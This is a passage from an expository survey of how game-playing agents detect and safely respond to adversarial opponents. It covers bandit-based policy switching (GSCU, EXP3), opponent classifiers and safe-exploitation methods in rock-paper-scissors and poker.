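A rejection is evidence that the opponent doesn't behave as modelled. The opponent could be an adversary, a beginner, a damaged robot or a strong player with an unfamiliar style, and the divergence in the step formula doesn't distinguish between them. It measures how much the opponent's choice of actions differs from the model's, regardless of who wins.

A test may also reject a normal opponent because the model is inaccurate. If normal opponents are modelled as playing at random but really play paper 35% of the time instead of a third, a likelihood-ratio test tuned to that difference would reject the model after about 7,400 rounds. A defender who learns a model from recorded games will always get some probabilities slightly wrong, so a sensitive enough test will eventually flag every opponent. A poor model can also make attackers harder to detect. In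 *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems*, a baseline network predicted normal robots' movements badly and had trouble detecting a "sneaky" hostile one.

Checking the score as well as the unfamiliarity of an opponent's play helps to separate threats from harmless opponents, since a beginner is unlikely to play unfamiliar moves and also win. It doesn't separate an adversary from a strong newcomer. Suppose a victim in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response to the victim is to play paper every round. A skilled player who notices the habit will do that, and so will an adversary trained against the victim. Their moves and results are identical, so no test based on the match could tell them apart.

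In richer games, a strong newcomer and an adversary may get different results against other opponents. A strong newcomer should beat many of them, while the adversary in You Shall Not Pass almost always loses to a runner that can't see it. The agent could check the opponent's record, or model the opponent from its moves and test that model against other agents in simulation. Telling the two apart matters most when the agent's response, such as masking, works against only one of them.

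## Choosing between a tailored response and a conservative policy

A victim that is losing can keep two policies, track the reward from each, and favour the one that does better. It then doesn't always need to know whether its opponent is an adversary or a strong newcomer. *Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents* (Fu, Tian and colleagues, 2022) introduces GSCU, an agent that works this way. Its *greedy* policy tries to win as much as possible on the assumption that the agent's current estimate of the opponent is correct. Its other policy is fixed and conservative. GSCU picks one of them before each *episode* (a complete game) and uses it until the game ends.

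### How the greedy policy works

Before the match, GSCU trains on the behaviour of a range of opponents. An encoder network compresses each opponent's behaviour into an *embedding*, a short list of numbers. A decoder network then predicts the opponent's actions from the embedding and the situation. It can do this well only if the embedding captures how the opponent plays, so opponents with similar habits tend to get similar embeddings.

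The greedy policy is a single network that takes the embedding as an extra input. A method that trains a separate best response to each known opponent has no suitable response to an opponent who plays somewhere between two of them. In rock-paper-scissors, the embedding could be how often the opponent plays each move. The network would learn to play paper against opponents who often play rock, and it could apply this to frequencies that weren't in its training data.

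During the match, the agent updates a probability distribution over embeddings. If it starts from a prior $p(z)$ and sees the opponent take actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in situations $o_1, \dots, o_n$, Bayes' rule gives the posterior

$$p(z \mid a_{1:n}, o_{1:n}) \;\propto\; p(z)\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(a_t \mid o_t, z)$$

where the decoder supplies each $p(a_t \mid o_t, z)$. The agent never has to decide which known type of opponent it faces, a step that Fu and colleagues consider ineffective. It does need records of the opponent's past episodes, and Fu and colleagues assume that it has them. In poker this is a generous assumption if the records include the cards of players who folded.

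Even a confident posterior can be wrong, because an adversary may play in a way that no embedding describes well. *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling*, by Jing, Li and colleagues, including some of GSCU's developers, warns that models trained on a fixed set of opponents generalise poorly to unknown ones. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) points out that a best response to an estimated strategy can be highly exploitable. A poker player might start cautiously, wait until the agent begins to exploit this, and then turn aggressive. GSCU needs its conservative policy for cases like these.

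### Regret and the bandit's update rule

An agent that changes policy between episodes needs a yardstick, and GSCU's is *regret*: how much more the best single policy would have earned over the same episodes. If $\sigma_j$ is the opponent's policy in episode $j$, $\pi_j$ is the agent's, and $u$ is the agent's expected payoff, Fu and colleagues define the regret after $T$ episodes as

$$R_T = \max_{\pi} \sum_{j=1}^{T} \big[u(\pi, \sigma_j) - u(\pi_j, \sigma_j)\big]$$

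If an opponent plays paper ten times and the agent plays rock four times and paper six times, the agent scores −4. Playing scissors every time would have scored 10, so the agent's regret is 14.

Choosing between the greedy and conservative policies is a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines. A gambler plays one machine at a time and never learns what the others would have paid. In the adversarial version, the payouts can follow any pattern at all. GSCU uses an algorithm called EXP3, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. EXP3 gives each policy $i$ a weight $w_i$, which starts at 1, and requires payoffs between 0 and 1. With two policies, each episode goes as follows:

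1. The agent plays policy $i$ with probability
$$p_i = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{w_i}{w_1 + w_2} + \frac{\gamma}{2}$$
where $\gamma$ sets how much it explores.
2. It receives a payoff $x_i$ and computes $\hat{x}_i = x_i / p_i$. The policy it didn't play gets an estimate of zero.
3. It multiplies each weight by $\exp(\gamma \hat{x}_i / 2)$.

Dividing by $p_i$ makes up for how rarely the agent tries some policies. If the agent plays a policy in one episode out of ten and receives a reward of 0.5, the estimate is 5 in that episode and 0 in the other nine, which averages 0.5 per episode.

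### The bandit after a run of losses

The table shows one possible sequence of episodes, with $\gamma = 0.4$, against an adversary that always beats the greedy policy (payoff 0) but only draws against the conservative one (payoff 0.5). The greedy policy's weight stays at 1 throughout.

| Episode | Chance of playing the conservative policy | Policy played | Payoff | Conservative weight afterwards |
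| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0% | Greedy | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50.0% | Conservative | 0.5 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 53.0% | Greedy | 0 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 53.0% | Conservative | 0.5 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 55.8% | Greedy | 0 | 1.48 |
| 6 | 55.8% | Conservative | 0.5 | 1.76 |
| 7 | 58.3% | | | |

After three losses and three draws, the chance of choosing the conservative policy has risen only from 50% to 58.3%. The losses did not change the weights, because a payoff of zero multiplies a weight by one. The greedy policy becomes less likely to be chosen only when the agent tries the conservative policy and gets a payoff above zero.

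On average, the log of the ratio between the two weights changes each episode by $\gamma/2$ times the difference in payoffs, which is 0.1 here. After 20 episodes, the agent plays conservatively about 73% of the time. This share cannot exceed 80%, because $\gamma$ reserves a fifth of the episodes for each policy.

A long match needs a smaller $\gamma$. The formula from Auer and colleagues gives about 0.028 for 1,000 episodes, so the agent explores less but also learns more slowly. This slower learning leads to larger losses in the toy rock-paper-scissors example. Against an opponent that always plays paper, the agent's detector limits the loss to seven points. If a bandit chooses between the agent's two policies instead, the agent plays rock in about 109 of the 1,000 rounds, plays at random in the rest, and loses about 109 points.

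The comparison reverses when the opponent disguises itself. An opponent that plays paper only six times in ten evades the detector and wins 600 points. It wins only about 100 against the bandit, because rock still earns less than random play and the agent gradually stops using it. The bandit responds to payoffs rather than to signs that something is wrong, so an opponent can't hide from it without giving up its winnings.

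For the same reason, the bandit doesn't raise false alarms about strange but harmless opponents. A classifier may flag a goalie that flails at random as an adversary, but the greedy policy keeps scoring against it, so that policy's weight keeps growing. The agent still loses some reward against ordinary opponents because it has to try both policies to determine which is better. Against an opponent that always plays scissors, it would play at random in about 109 rounds that it could have won with rock.

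The bandit doesn't help in a single decisive game, because it starts by choosing at random between the two policies and can't learn until the game is over. A runner that meets its adversary only once needs a detector that works during the game.

### What the regret bound promises

Auer and colleagues prove that, with the right $\gamma$, EXP3 falls short of the better of two policies by at most

$$2\sqrt{e-1}\,\sqrt{2T\ln 2} \;\approx\; 3.1\sqrt{T}$$

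in expectation. The same constant, 3.1, appears in GSCU's regret theorem. If payoffs range from $a$ to $b$ instead of 0 to 1, the shortfall grows by a factor of $b-a$. In terms of the regret defined above,

$$R_T(\text{GSCU}) \;\le\; \min\{R_T(\text{greedy}),\, R_T(\text{conservative})\} + 3.1\,(b-a)\sqrt{T}$$

Fu and colleagues say that, in theory, this gives lower regret than sticking to either policy. That seems slightly too strong, because an agent that happened to use the better policy from the start could outperform GSCU. The bandit's advantage is that it doesn't require knowing in advance which policy is better.

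The bound on the shortfall per episode shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the guarantee is weak in a short match. In Kuhn poker, one of GSCU's test games, each player puts in one chip and can add at most one more, so a player wins or loses at most two chips per hand and the range is 4. With perfect play, the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. If each hand is an episode, the bound takes about 49,000 hands to fall to that amount. The real shortfall may be much smaller, as in the rock-paper-scissors example, where the bound allows a loss of 195 points and the agent loses 109.

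A defender might prefer an agent that never falls more than a fixed amount behind its conservative policy, however long the match lasts. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) cites a proof by Lattimore that an agent that sees only the payoff of the action it took generally cannot guarantee this while also ensuring that its regret against every other action grows more slowly than $T$. Such an agent has to risk some losses to find out whether another action is better. An agent that can see what every action would have earned can meet both requirements, and *Best of Both Worlds* shows that an agent without that information can also meet them under an extra assumption about the safe strategy.

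### Tests in Kuhn poker and predator-prey

Fu and colleagues tested GSCU in Kuhn poker and in a predator-prey game where simulated agents chase one another across a plane. They used four kinds of opponent sequence: opponents from the training set, unseen opponents, a mix of the two, and an opponent that kept learning during the match. The learning opponent used Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm that Gleave and colleagues used to train their adversaries. The code includes five starting points for this opponent in Kuhn poker.

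Fu and colleagues report that GSCU did better than state-of-the-art methods in these experiments, and their slides show the results as average returns. A high average could come from beating weak opponents by large margins, so a comparison with the conservative policy alone is more useful to a defender.

Of the cases so far, the learning opponent is the closest to an adaptive adversary, because it trains against the whole agent, including the switch. But it can learn only during the match, while GSCU is also adjusting to it. The adversaries in the robot games trained for 20 million time steps before they were tested. An attacker with a copy of GSCU could also practise against it without a time limit, resetting GSCU's weights and posterior before each practice match.

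*Exp3.P-Based Autonomous Decision Algorithm Against Nonstationary Opponents With Partially Known Policies* presents a very similar agent that uses a different bandit algorithm, also tested on Kuhn poker and a predator-prey game. EXP3's bound holds for the expected payoff, so the result of an unlucky match can be much worse. Auer and colleagues describe a more complex algorithm that limits regret with high probability, which suits a defender concerned about the worst matches.

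### When the opponent reacts to the agent's choices

Auer and colleagues assume that each machine's payouts are fixed before the gambler starts. The definition of regret has a similar limit, since it compares what the agent earned with what another policy would have earned against the same opponent policies. A real opponent might have responded differently to that other policy.

Imagine an opponent that attacks after any episode in which the agent played greedily and otherwise plays normally. The agent's payoffs are:

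| Agent's policy | Opponent attacks | Opponent plays normally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Conservative | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The greedy policy earns more than the conservative one in every episode, so the bandit shifts towards it and the agent ends up earning about 0.3 per episode, with almost no regret. But an agent that always played conservatively would have earned 0.6, because it would never have provoked an attack. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, address part of this problem by looking for agents with low regret against several classes of opponents at once.

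The agent misses a gain here, but its losses are still limited. The proof for EXP3 also works when the opponent reacts to earlier episodes, as long as it can't see the agent's next random choice. If the conservative policy earns at least $v$ per episode against any opponent, GSCU's expected total is therefore at least $vT - 3.1\,(b-a)\sqrt{T}$. Auer and colleagues prove a similar result for repeated games.

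The outcome then depends on $v$, which may be very low for a policy that is merely cautious. If an attacker trains an opponent that beats both of the agent's policies every time, the agent loses every game because the bandit has no better policy to switch to. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) makes a related criticism, listing GSCU among methods that exploit opponents robustly but don't also ensure safety.

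An opponent could also mislead the bandit by losing on purpose at first. Against the rock-paper-scissors agent, it could play scissors for 500 rounds, which makes rock look excellent, and then play paper for 500. The agent would win about 400 points in the first half and lose about 400 in the second, so the opponent would roughly break even. Against a likelihood-ratio test, by contrast, an adversary can build up evidence in its favour by playing normally, without losing anything. Misleading the bandit becomes profitable when some episodes matter more than others, because the opponent can lose the low-stakes episodes and attack in the high-stakes ones.

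The same match also shows that this definition of regret leaves out policies that change partway through. Always playing rock and always playing at random would both have scored about zero, so the agent has almost no regret relative to either. Switching from rock to random play at the halfway point would have scored 500. Auer and colleagues give other versions of their algorithm that bound regret relative to policies that switch, but the bound grows with the number of switches.

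### Naming the opponent correctly may not be enough

GSCU changes policy only between games, so each policy starts from the positions it trained on. A fallback that takes over mid-game has to continue from whatever position the previous policy reached. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) studied switching at every time step and found that the agent could earn more by not trying to identify its opponent.

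In their game, two pursuers on a 25-by-25 grid with obstacles try to catch an evader before it reaches a destination that only the evader knows. One pursuer flies above the buildings and sees a wide area. The other moves on the ground with a narrower view, and only the ground pursuer can catch the evader. A game lasts at most 100 steps. The pursuers earn a reward only for a capture, and the reward is larger for earlier captures.

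*Level-k* reasoning is used to create the evader and pursuer policies. A level-0 evader ignores the pursuers and mixes a path planner with random movement. Each higher level trains to beat an opponent one level below. This produced nine evaders and nine pursuer policies, one trained against each evader. When the pursuers used one policy for the whole game, their win rates were on average 32% higher with the policy trained against the evader they faced than with the others.

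At the start of each game, the researchers drew one of the nine evaders at random without telling the pursuers which. They then compared three ways of choosing a pursuer policy at each step:

- An offline classifier guessed the evader's level and used the matching policy. It trained on games in which the pursuers had kept to one policy throughout.
- An on-policy classifier worked the same way but trained on games that it had steered itself.
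- A reward-trained selector learned by reinforcement learning which policy to use. It had no instruction to identify the evader.

The reward-trained selector earned 11.2% more than the on-policy classifier and 19.8% more than the offline one. The offline classifier's accuracy began to fall after about five steps, probably because its switching led to situations missing from its training data. It also had at most 3.6 million steps of data, while the other two had 40 million, so less training may explain some of its deficit.

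The on-policy classifier generally became more accurate as the game went on but still earned less than the selector. The selector used the matching policy only intermittently, and late in the game it did so no more often than if it had picked among the nine policies at random.

One explanation is that some mistakes lose more games than others. The runner in You Shall Not Pass wins 53% of games against the normal blocker and 14% against the adversary. With the mask, it wins 22% against the normal blocker and 99% against the adversary. If there is a 60% chance that the blocker is normal, the runner can expect to win 37% of games unmasked and 53% masked, so it should use the mask even though its opponent is probably normal.

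Kalanther and colleagues also suspected that the matching policy can be a poor choice in positions created by other policies. To test this, they let a classifier choose the policy for a while, then revealed the evader's true level and used the matching policy for the rest of the game. Returns fell rapidly as the reveal was delayed. With a long enough delay, pursuers who knew the true level did worse than the reward-trained selector. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the selector had controlled the whole game, while the informed pursuers inherited the classifier's earlier mistakes and had less time left. Still, a defender should test a fallback from the positions in which the alarm will go off, as well as from the start of the game.

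The reward-trained selector performed about as well as a policy trained to choose the pursuers' movements directly, with 60% fewer training steps, not counting the work of building the nine policies. Kalanther and colleagues say the selector is harder to train than the classifiers. In every test, it faced evaders from its own training set that kept the same level throughout the game, and no evader was trained to beat it.

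### Caution inside a single policy

An agent can also do without a switch if its tailored policy is cautious from the start. Wu, Tang and colleagues, in *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games* (2023), considered an agent that has recordings of its opponent but can't practise against it. When they trained a best response to a model of the opponent built from recordings in Google Football, a simulated football game, the policy overfitted to the model and did worse against the real opponent.

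Their alternative is to prepare for the worst opponent that fits the recordings. If $C_D$ is the set of opponent policies that agree with the recorded behaviour, and $J(\pi, \mu)$ is the agent's expected return against opponent $\mu$, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\mu \in C_D} J(\pi, \mu)$$

The agent can exploit habits that appear in the recordings, but in every other situation it has to assume the opponent will do as much damage as possible. To approximate this, Wu and colleagues train the agent alongside a model opponent that gains whatever the agent loses and is penalized for departing from the recorded actions. The method outperformed less cautious ones in a maze, a predator-prey game, a MuJoCo robot game and Google Football.

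They also prove that the trained policy's worst-case return is close to the best possible, but the guarantee requires a very accurate model. If $\delta$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real opponent and the model in recorded situations, $\gamma$ is now the discount factor, and $R_M$ is the largest possible return in absolute value, the gap is at most

$$R_M\sqrt{2\delta}\,\Big(1 + \frac{2\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)$$

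If an opponent takes each of two actions half the time, a model that gives one of them a 57% chance has a divergence of about 0.01. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is then 28 times $R_M$, although two policies can never differ by more than twice $R_M$. The divergence has to fall below about 0.0017 before the bound is tighter than that limit.

Wu and colleagues assume that the opponent's policy is fixed. An adversary that knows the agent will study its recorded games could play differently in them than in the real match. The agent would then be relying on habits the adversary no longer has, even in situations that appear in the recordings.

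## Falling back on equilibrium play in poker and other zero-sum games

An adversary can also fake a habit during a match. Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors at random for 20 rounds while counting the opponent's moves, then always plays the best response to its count. The adversary plays rock in those 20 rounds and breaks even on average, as any move does against random play. The agent then plays paper, and the adversary switches to scissors. After about ten losses, the agent switches to rock, but the adversary has kept the same count and switches to paper in the same round. It can predict every later move this way, so the agent loses all 980 rounds after the first 20.

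McCracken and Bowling (2004) argue in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* that more complex opponent models reduce this problem but don't remove it. A model that could handle every opponent would have to handle opponents that are modelling the agent, and so on without end.

Playing at random in rock-paper-scissors protects an agent from an opponent who only pretends to favour rock, but on average it wins nothing from one who really does. In two-player zero-sum games, an agent can do better with *safe exploitation*. It plays an equilibrium strategy by default and departs from it only as far as it can while keeping its expected payoff at or above what equilibrium play guarantees. Safe exploitation has a proof of this guarantee, which masking and policies that merely seem cautious lack.

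### Limiting what the agent can lose

McCracken and Bowling call a strategy *ε-safe* if its exploitability is at most $\varepsilon$. An agent that suspects its opponent of favouring rock might play paper 43% of the time, rock 33% and scissors 23%. This strategy earns 0.2 points per round if the opponent always plays rock and loses at most 0.1 per round against anyone else, so it is 0.1-safe.

A fixed $\varepsilon$ isn't enough, because an adversary could collect that 0.1 in every round. McCracken and Bowling's algorithm, Safe Policy Selection, therefore adjusts it after each round:

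$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + f(t+1) + u(\pi_t, a_t) - v^*$$

Here $u(\pi_t, a_t)$ is the expected payoff of the agent's strategy against the opponent's move, and $v^*$ is the value of the game. In round $t$ the agent uses its model to choose an $\varepsilon_t$-safe strategy. The agent can take more risk in the next round if that strategy earns more than the value of the game, and must take less if it earns less. The function $f$ is an allowance that shrinks over time and lets the agent take some risk before it has won anything.

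The agent's total expected loss, relative to the value of the game, can't exceed the sum of these allowances. McCracken and Bowling used $f(t) = \beta/t$, where $\beta$ is the most the agent can lose in one round relative to the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors $\beta$ is 1, and the allowances add up to about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds. An adversary that takes 980 points from the agent with the simple count could take at most about 7.5 from this agent on average. The limit for the bandit that switches between two policies was 195 points, but the bandit used only its own payoffs, while this algorithm needs the rules of the game and the opponent's moves.

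McCracken and Bowling tried the algorithm on 24 programs from the first international rock-paper-scissors programming contest. They added it to one program at a time and replayed the whole tournament 50 times. Fifteen of the 24 scored significantly higher with it, and four scored lower, though not significantly. Every modified program finished with a positive score, including five that had lost points without it. None of the opponents had trained against the modified programs, so the evidence about deliberate attacks comes from the proof.

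### Gifts

The allowance lets the agent risk points it hasn't earned. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) found a way to do without it. In 2011 they had conjectured that no agent could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game, but they later disproved this, as Jeary and Turrini recount.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's method depends on *gifts*. An opponent gives a gift when its strategy isn't a best response to one of the agent's equilibrium strategies, so the agent gains just by playing that equilibrium strategy.

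Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every strategy earns zero on average against uniformly random play. Even an opponent who always plays rock is playing a best response to it. An agent that risks only what it has gained from gifts therefore has to play at random for the whole match.

Suppose the game had a fourth move, "pass", which loses to rock, paper and scissors and ties with itself. Passing is always worse than choosing among the other three moves at random, so adding it doesn't change the equilibrium or the value of the game. But an agent that chooses among those three moves at random wins a point whenever its opponent passes.

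The agent can now follow a rule that Ganzfried and Sandholm call "risk what you've won in expectation":

1. It starts with a budget $k_1 = 0$.
2. In each round, it plays the best response to its opponent model among the $k_t$-safe strategies.
3. It then updates the budget to $k_{t+1} = k_t + u(\pi_t, a_t) - v^*$.

This is the 2004 algorithm without the allowance. The proof is short. A $k_t$-safe strategy can't lose more than $k_t$ relative to the value of the game, so the budget never falls below zero. The budget is also the running total of everything the agent has earned above that value:

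$$k_{T+1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(\pi_t, a_t) - v^*\big] \ge 0$$

The agent's expected total is therefore at least $T v^*$, the amount it would get by playing the equilibrium strategy against a perfect opponent throughout. This holds however the opponent chooses its moves. Even an adversary that knows the agent's model, budget and rule, and has trained against them for any length of time, can't push the agent's expected average below the value of the game.

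The trap from the start of this section no longer gains the adversary anything. If the adversary plays rock 20 times, the agent's budget is still zero and it keeps playing at random. To make the agent stop playing at random, the adversary has to pass once, which loses it a point. It then returns to rock, the agent plays paper, and after 99 more rocks the budget is 100. When the adversary switches to scissors, it can win those 100 points back, but then the budget is empty and the agent returns to random play, so the adversary only breaks even.

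### Why lucky winnings don't count

The budget counts the expected payoff of the agent's strategy against the opponent's move, which can differ from the round's score. Suppose the agent instead risked its actual winnings in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. It plays at random until it is a point ahead, then plays paper because the opponent has seemed to favour rock. An adversary that knows this plays scissors whenever the agent is ahead.

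After one round, the agent is ahead, level or behind with equal probability. If it is ahead, it loses its point in the second round. Otherwise it plays at random again and gains nothing on average. Its expected score after two rounds is

$$\tfrac13(1-1) + \tfrac13(0) + \tfrac13(-1) = -\tfrac13$$

The adversary wins back the points the agent gained through good luck, but the agent's losses from bad luck remain. As a result, the agent loses about 20 points on average over 1,000 rounds, even though it never risks more points than it has.

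Luck is harder to separate from gifts in poker because a single hand reveals only a small part of the opponent's strategy. In the version that Jeary and Turrini describe, the agent sees the opponent's cards after each hand and works out the best strategy consistent with those cards and the opponent's actions. The budget grows only if even that strategy earns the opponent less than it should. A failed bluff adds nothing if a perfect player might have made it too. In real poker, players who fold don't show their cards, so an agent would have to allow for any hand that could justify the opponent's play.

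### When the equilibrium is only approximate

Libratus, a program that beat top professionals at two-player no-limit poker, used a simplified game that treated similar hands and bet sizes as the same. The equilibrium of the simplified game has weaknesses in the full game, so an agent that relies on it can't guarantee itself $v^*$, even if it never tries to exploit its opponent.

Jeary and Turrini replace $v^*$ with the worst-case payoff of the policy the agent already has:

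$$v'(\pi) = \min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma)$$

The rest of the method stays the same, and the agent's expected total over $T$ hands is at least $T v'$, so trying to exploit opponents never makes the agent's worst case worse than that of its original policy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* proposes a similar standard called *adaptation safety*. Because most strategies for large games are already somewhat exploitable, the standard requires only that adapting not make an agent more exploitable.

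Jeary and Turrini tested their versions of the algorithms in a variant of Kuhn poker with six cards. They solved smaller games with three, four or five cards and extended the solutions to all six. The table shows how many chips the policy from the three-card game won or lost per 1,000 hands. This policy is guaranteed to lose at most 97.8 chips.

| Opponent | Original policy | With safe exploitation |
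| --- | --- | --- |
| Plays at random | +35.6 | +481.3 |
| Plays near the equilibrium, with errors | −55.3 | −19.2 |
| Plays at random for 100 hands, then a best response | −84.5 | −47.2 |
| Plays an approximate equilibrium | −70.6 | −62.1 |

The agent acts first in every hand, which is a disadvantage, so even perfect play would lose about 61 chips to the last opponent. The opponent in the third row is roughly a teach-then-exploit attacker. It failed to profit from the agent's attempt to exploit it, and the agent kept 37 chips that the original policy would have lost. But it taught the agent by playing randomly, and a cleverer attacker would have chosen a more misleading way to play.

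Safe exploitation's guarantee is only as good as the original policy. In a variant with four bet sizes, a policy that had learned to use only one lost 297 chips per 1,000 hands in the worst case, compared with 56 for an equilibrium strategy. Safe exploitation doesn't fix that weakness, so an adversary that finds it can win the extra chips.

The agent also needs to know $v'$, which requires finding the exact best response to its policy. In a very large game, a designer could instead estimate $v'$ by training an adversary and measuring how much it wins. But a better adversary might win more, so the true guarantee could be lower than the estimate.

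### A dial between caution and greed

A budget limits how much the agent can risk, but the agent still has to choose a strategy. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced the *restricted Nash response*, a better compromise than playing the best response in some rounds and the equilibrium strategy in the others.

The agent solves a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the agent's model of it, $\sigma_{\text{fix}}$, with probability $p$, and can do anything it likes otherwise. The agent's strategy is the one that achieves

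$$\max_{\pi}\Big[\,p\,u(\pi, \sigma_{\text{fix}}) + (1-p)\min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma)\Big]$$

Setting $p = 0$ gives equilibrium play, and $p = 1$ gives a best response to the model. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, if the model predicts that the opponent always plays rock, the values in between give only one compromise strategy.

| $p$ | Agent's strategy | Gain per round if the model is right | Largest loss per round if it is wrong |
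| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1/3 | Random play | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | 1 |

An agent that played paper in a third of rounds and at random in the rest would also risk 0.33, but it would gain only 0.33 if the model was right. The restricted response gains twice as much for the same risk because it never plays scissors, which loses to rock, and because playing rock limits its losses if the opponent switches to scissors.

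Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, notes that a restricted Nash response is also the best response to the opponent model among the $\varepsilon$-safe strategies, for some $\varepsilon$. So $p$ and $\varepsilon$ both control the tradeoff between exploiting the model and limiting losses if it is wrong.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) measures the trade-off in Leduc hold'em, a poker game small enough to solve completely. Its version applies the restriction separately at each decision instead of once per hand. Against an opponent that called too often, $p = 0.5$ earned 46% of what a full best response would have earned and was only 6% as exploitable. Against an opponent with only mild faults, the safer settings earned almost nothing, and the full best response was the most exploitable strategy tested, with a potential loss of 3.01 chips per hand. When an opponent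 is nearly perfect, the agent's options are almost equally good, and a best response plays one of them every time for a tiny gain.

If $p$ stays fixed, the agent in the example above can still lose a third of a point in every round, so it also needs a budget that limits its losses.

### Exploiting an opponent through search

A restricted Nash response covers the whole game, so the agent has to solve the game again whenever its model of the opponent changes. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) adapts the idea to programs that search during play. Its method, safe exploitation search, starts from a strategy computed in advance and refines it only for the part of the game that the players have reached.

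Suppose the opponent could hold any of several hands at that point. For each hand $i$, let $m_i$ be how much less the opponent can win with it against the new strategy than it was expected to win against the old one. If $\hat{p}_i$ is the agent's estimate of how likely the opponent is to hold that hand, the search maximizes

$$\alpha\sum_i \hat{p}_i\,m_i + (1-\alpha)\min_i m_i$$

The first term rewards the agent for doing well against the hands it expects, and the second for doing well against the hand it does worst against. The setting $\alpha$ controls the balance between the two. The agent uses its model only to guess the opponent's cards, and assumes that the opponent plays perfectly from then on.

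Not trusting the model's predictions of the opponent's later actions helped when Liu and colleagues compared the method with a version that also trusted those predictions. Both used the same slightly inaccurate model of a fairly strong poker opponent.

| $\alpha$ | Exploitability, hands only | Winnings, hands only | Exploitability, full model | Winnings, full model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
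| 0 | 29.4 | 5.2 | 29.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.3 | 28.1 | 6.2 | 34.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 42.0 | 6.0 | 134.4 | −27.2 |
| 1 | 55.1 | 3.3 | 981.5 | −88.9 |

Liu and colleagues warn that $\alpha$ has a slightly different meaning in the two methods, but no setting of the full model did better than the cautious starting point. In a larger poker game, the search took 10 seconds of processor time per round, while a restricted Nash response took about 190 seconds and was much more exploitable.

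The safety proof is weaker than these results suggest. Let $\tau$ be the largest relative difference between the estimated probability of a hand and its probability in equilibrium play. The extra exploitability is at most

$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-(2\tau+1)\alpha}$$

where $\Delta$ measures the errors in the strategy computed in advance. If the agent thinks one hand is twice as likely as it would be in equilibrium play, $\tau$ is 1. The bound is then ten times as large at $\alpha = 0.3$ as it is at $\alpha = 0$, and from $\alpha = 1/3$ there is no bound at all. A perfectly accurate estimate can cause this, because an opponent who plays strangely really will hold unusual hands. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* makes a similar complaint, that the method doesn't always guarantee safety or higher profits.

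### What a wrong belief costs

No choice of dial or search method can remove the trade-off completely. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that receives a prediction of its opponent's type and doesn't know whether to trust it. The agent's *missed opportunity* is its largest shortfall, relative to a player who knows the true type, when the prediction is right. Its *risk* is the largest such shortfall when the prediction may be wrong.

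Their example is matching pennies. Both players choose heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 point if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. The agent hears that its opponent always plays heads, and plays heads with probability $x$:

- If the prediction is right, the agent earns $2x - 1$ when it could have earned 1, so it misses $2 - 2x$.
- If the opponent really always plays tails, the agent earns $1 - 2x$ when it could have earned 1, so it falls short by $2x$.

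The missed profit and the risk add up to 2 points per round for any $x$, so any extra profit adds an equal amount of risk. An agent that trusts the prediction completely misses nothing but risks 2 points, while an agent that ignores it misses 1 and risks 1.

Li and colleagues prove that there are games of every size with a tradeoff this severe, though in other games it is milder. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that responds to a prediction of rock by playing paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third falls 0.33 short of the best response's payoff if the prediction is right and up to 1.33 short if it is wrong, for a total of 1.67.

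The result also extends to games that move through many situations, but the upper bounds there are very loose. In a fair game with a discount factor of 0.9, the bound on the missed opportunity of an agent that ignores its predictions is 411 times the largest single reward, although no two policies in such a game can differ in value by more than 20 times that reward.

The trade-off applies to a single decision. Over a long match, an agent can keep track of gifts, the points its opponent has already given up, and risk only those points when it leaves its equilibrium strategy. Matching pennies has no gifts, so the agent would never leave its equilibrium strategy in that game.

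### Checking an exploit before using it

The proofs for earlier methods depend on how the agent constructs its strategy. Li and Huang's agent can construct a strategy by any method. It then directly computes how much a perfect opponent could win against that strategy, and does not play it if the amount is over a set limit.

The agent begins with the equilibrium strategy and records how often the opponent takes each action in 12 groups of similar situations. It treats a habit as real only when the evidence remains valid under continuous checking, as in the gambler's test for a change of behaviour. It then assumes the smallest deviation from equilibrium that fits the evidence and computes restricted responses at several settings of $p$. Before using one, it certifies the finished strategy by computing its exploitability, which was limited to 0.15 chips per hand in Leduc hold'em. A bad opponent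 model can lead the agent to a strategy that earns nothing, but not to one that exceeds this limit. The check took about three milliseconds, compared with almost seven seconds to compute each restricted response.

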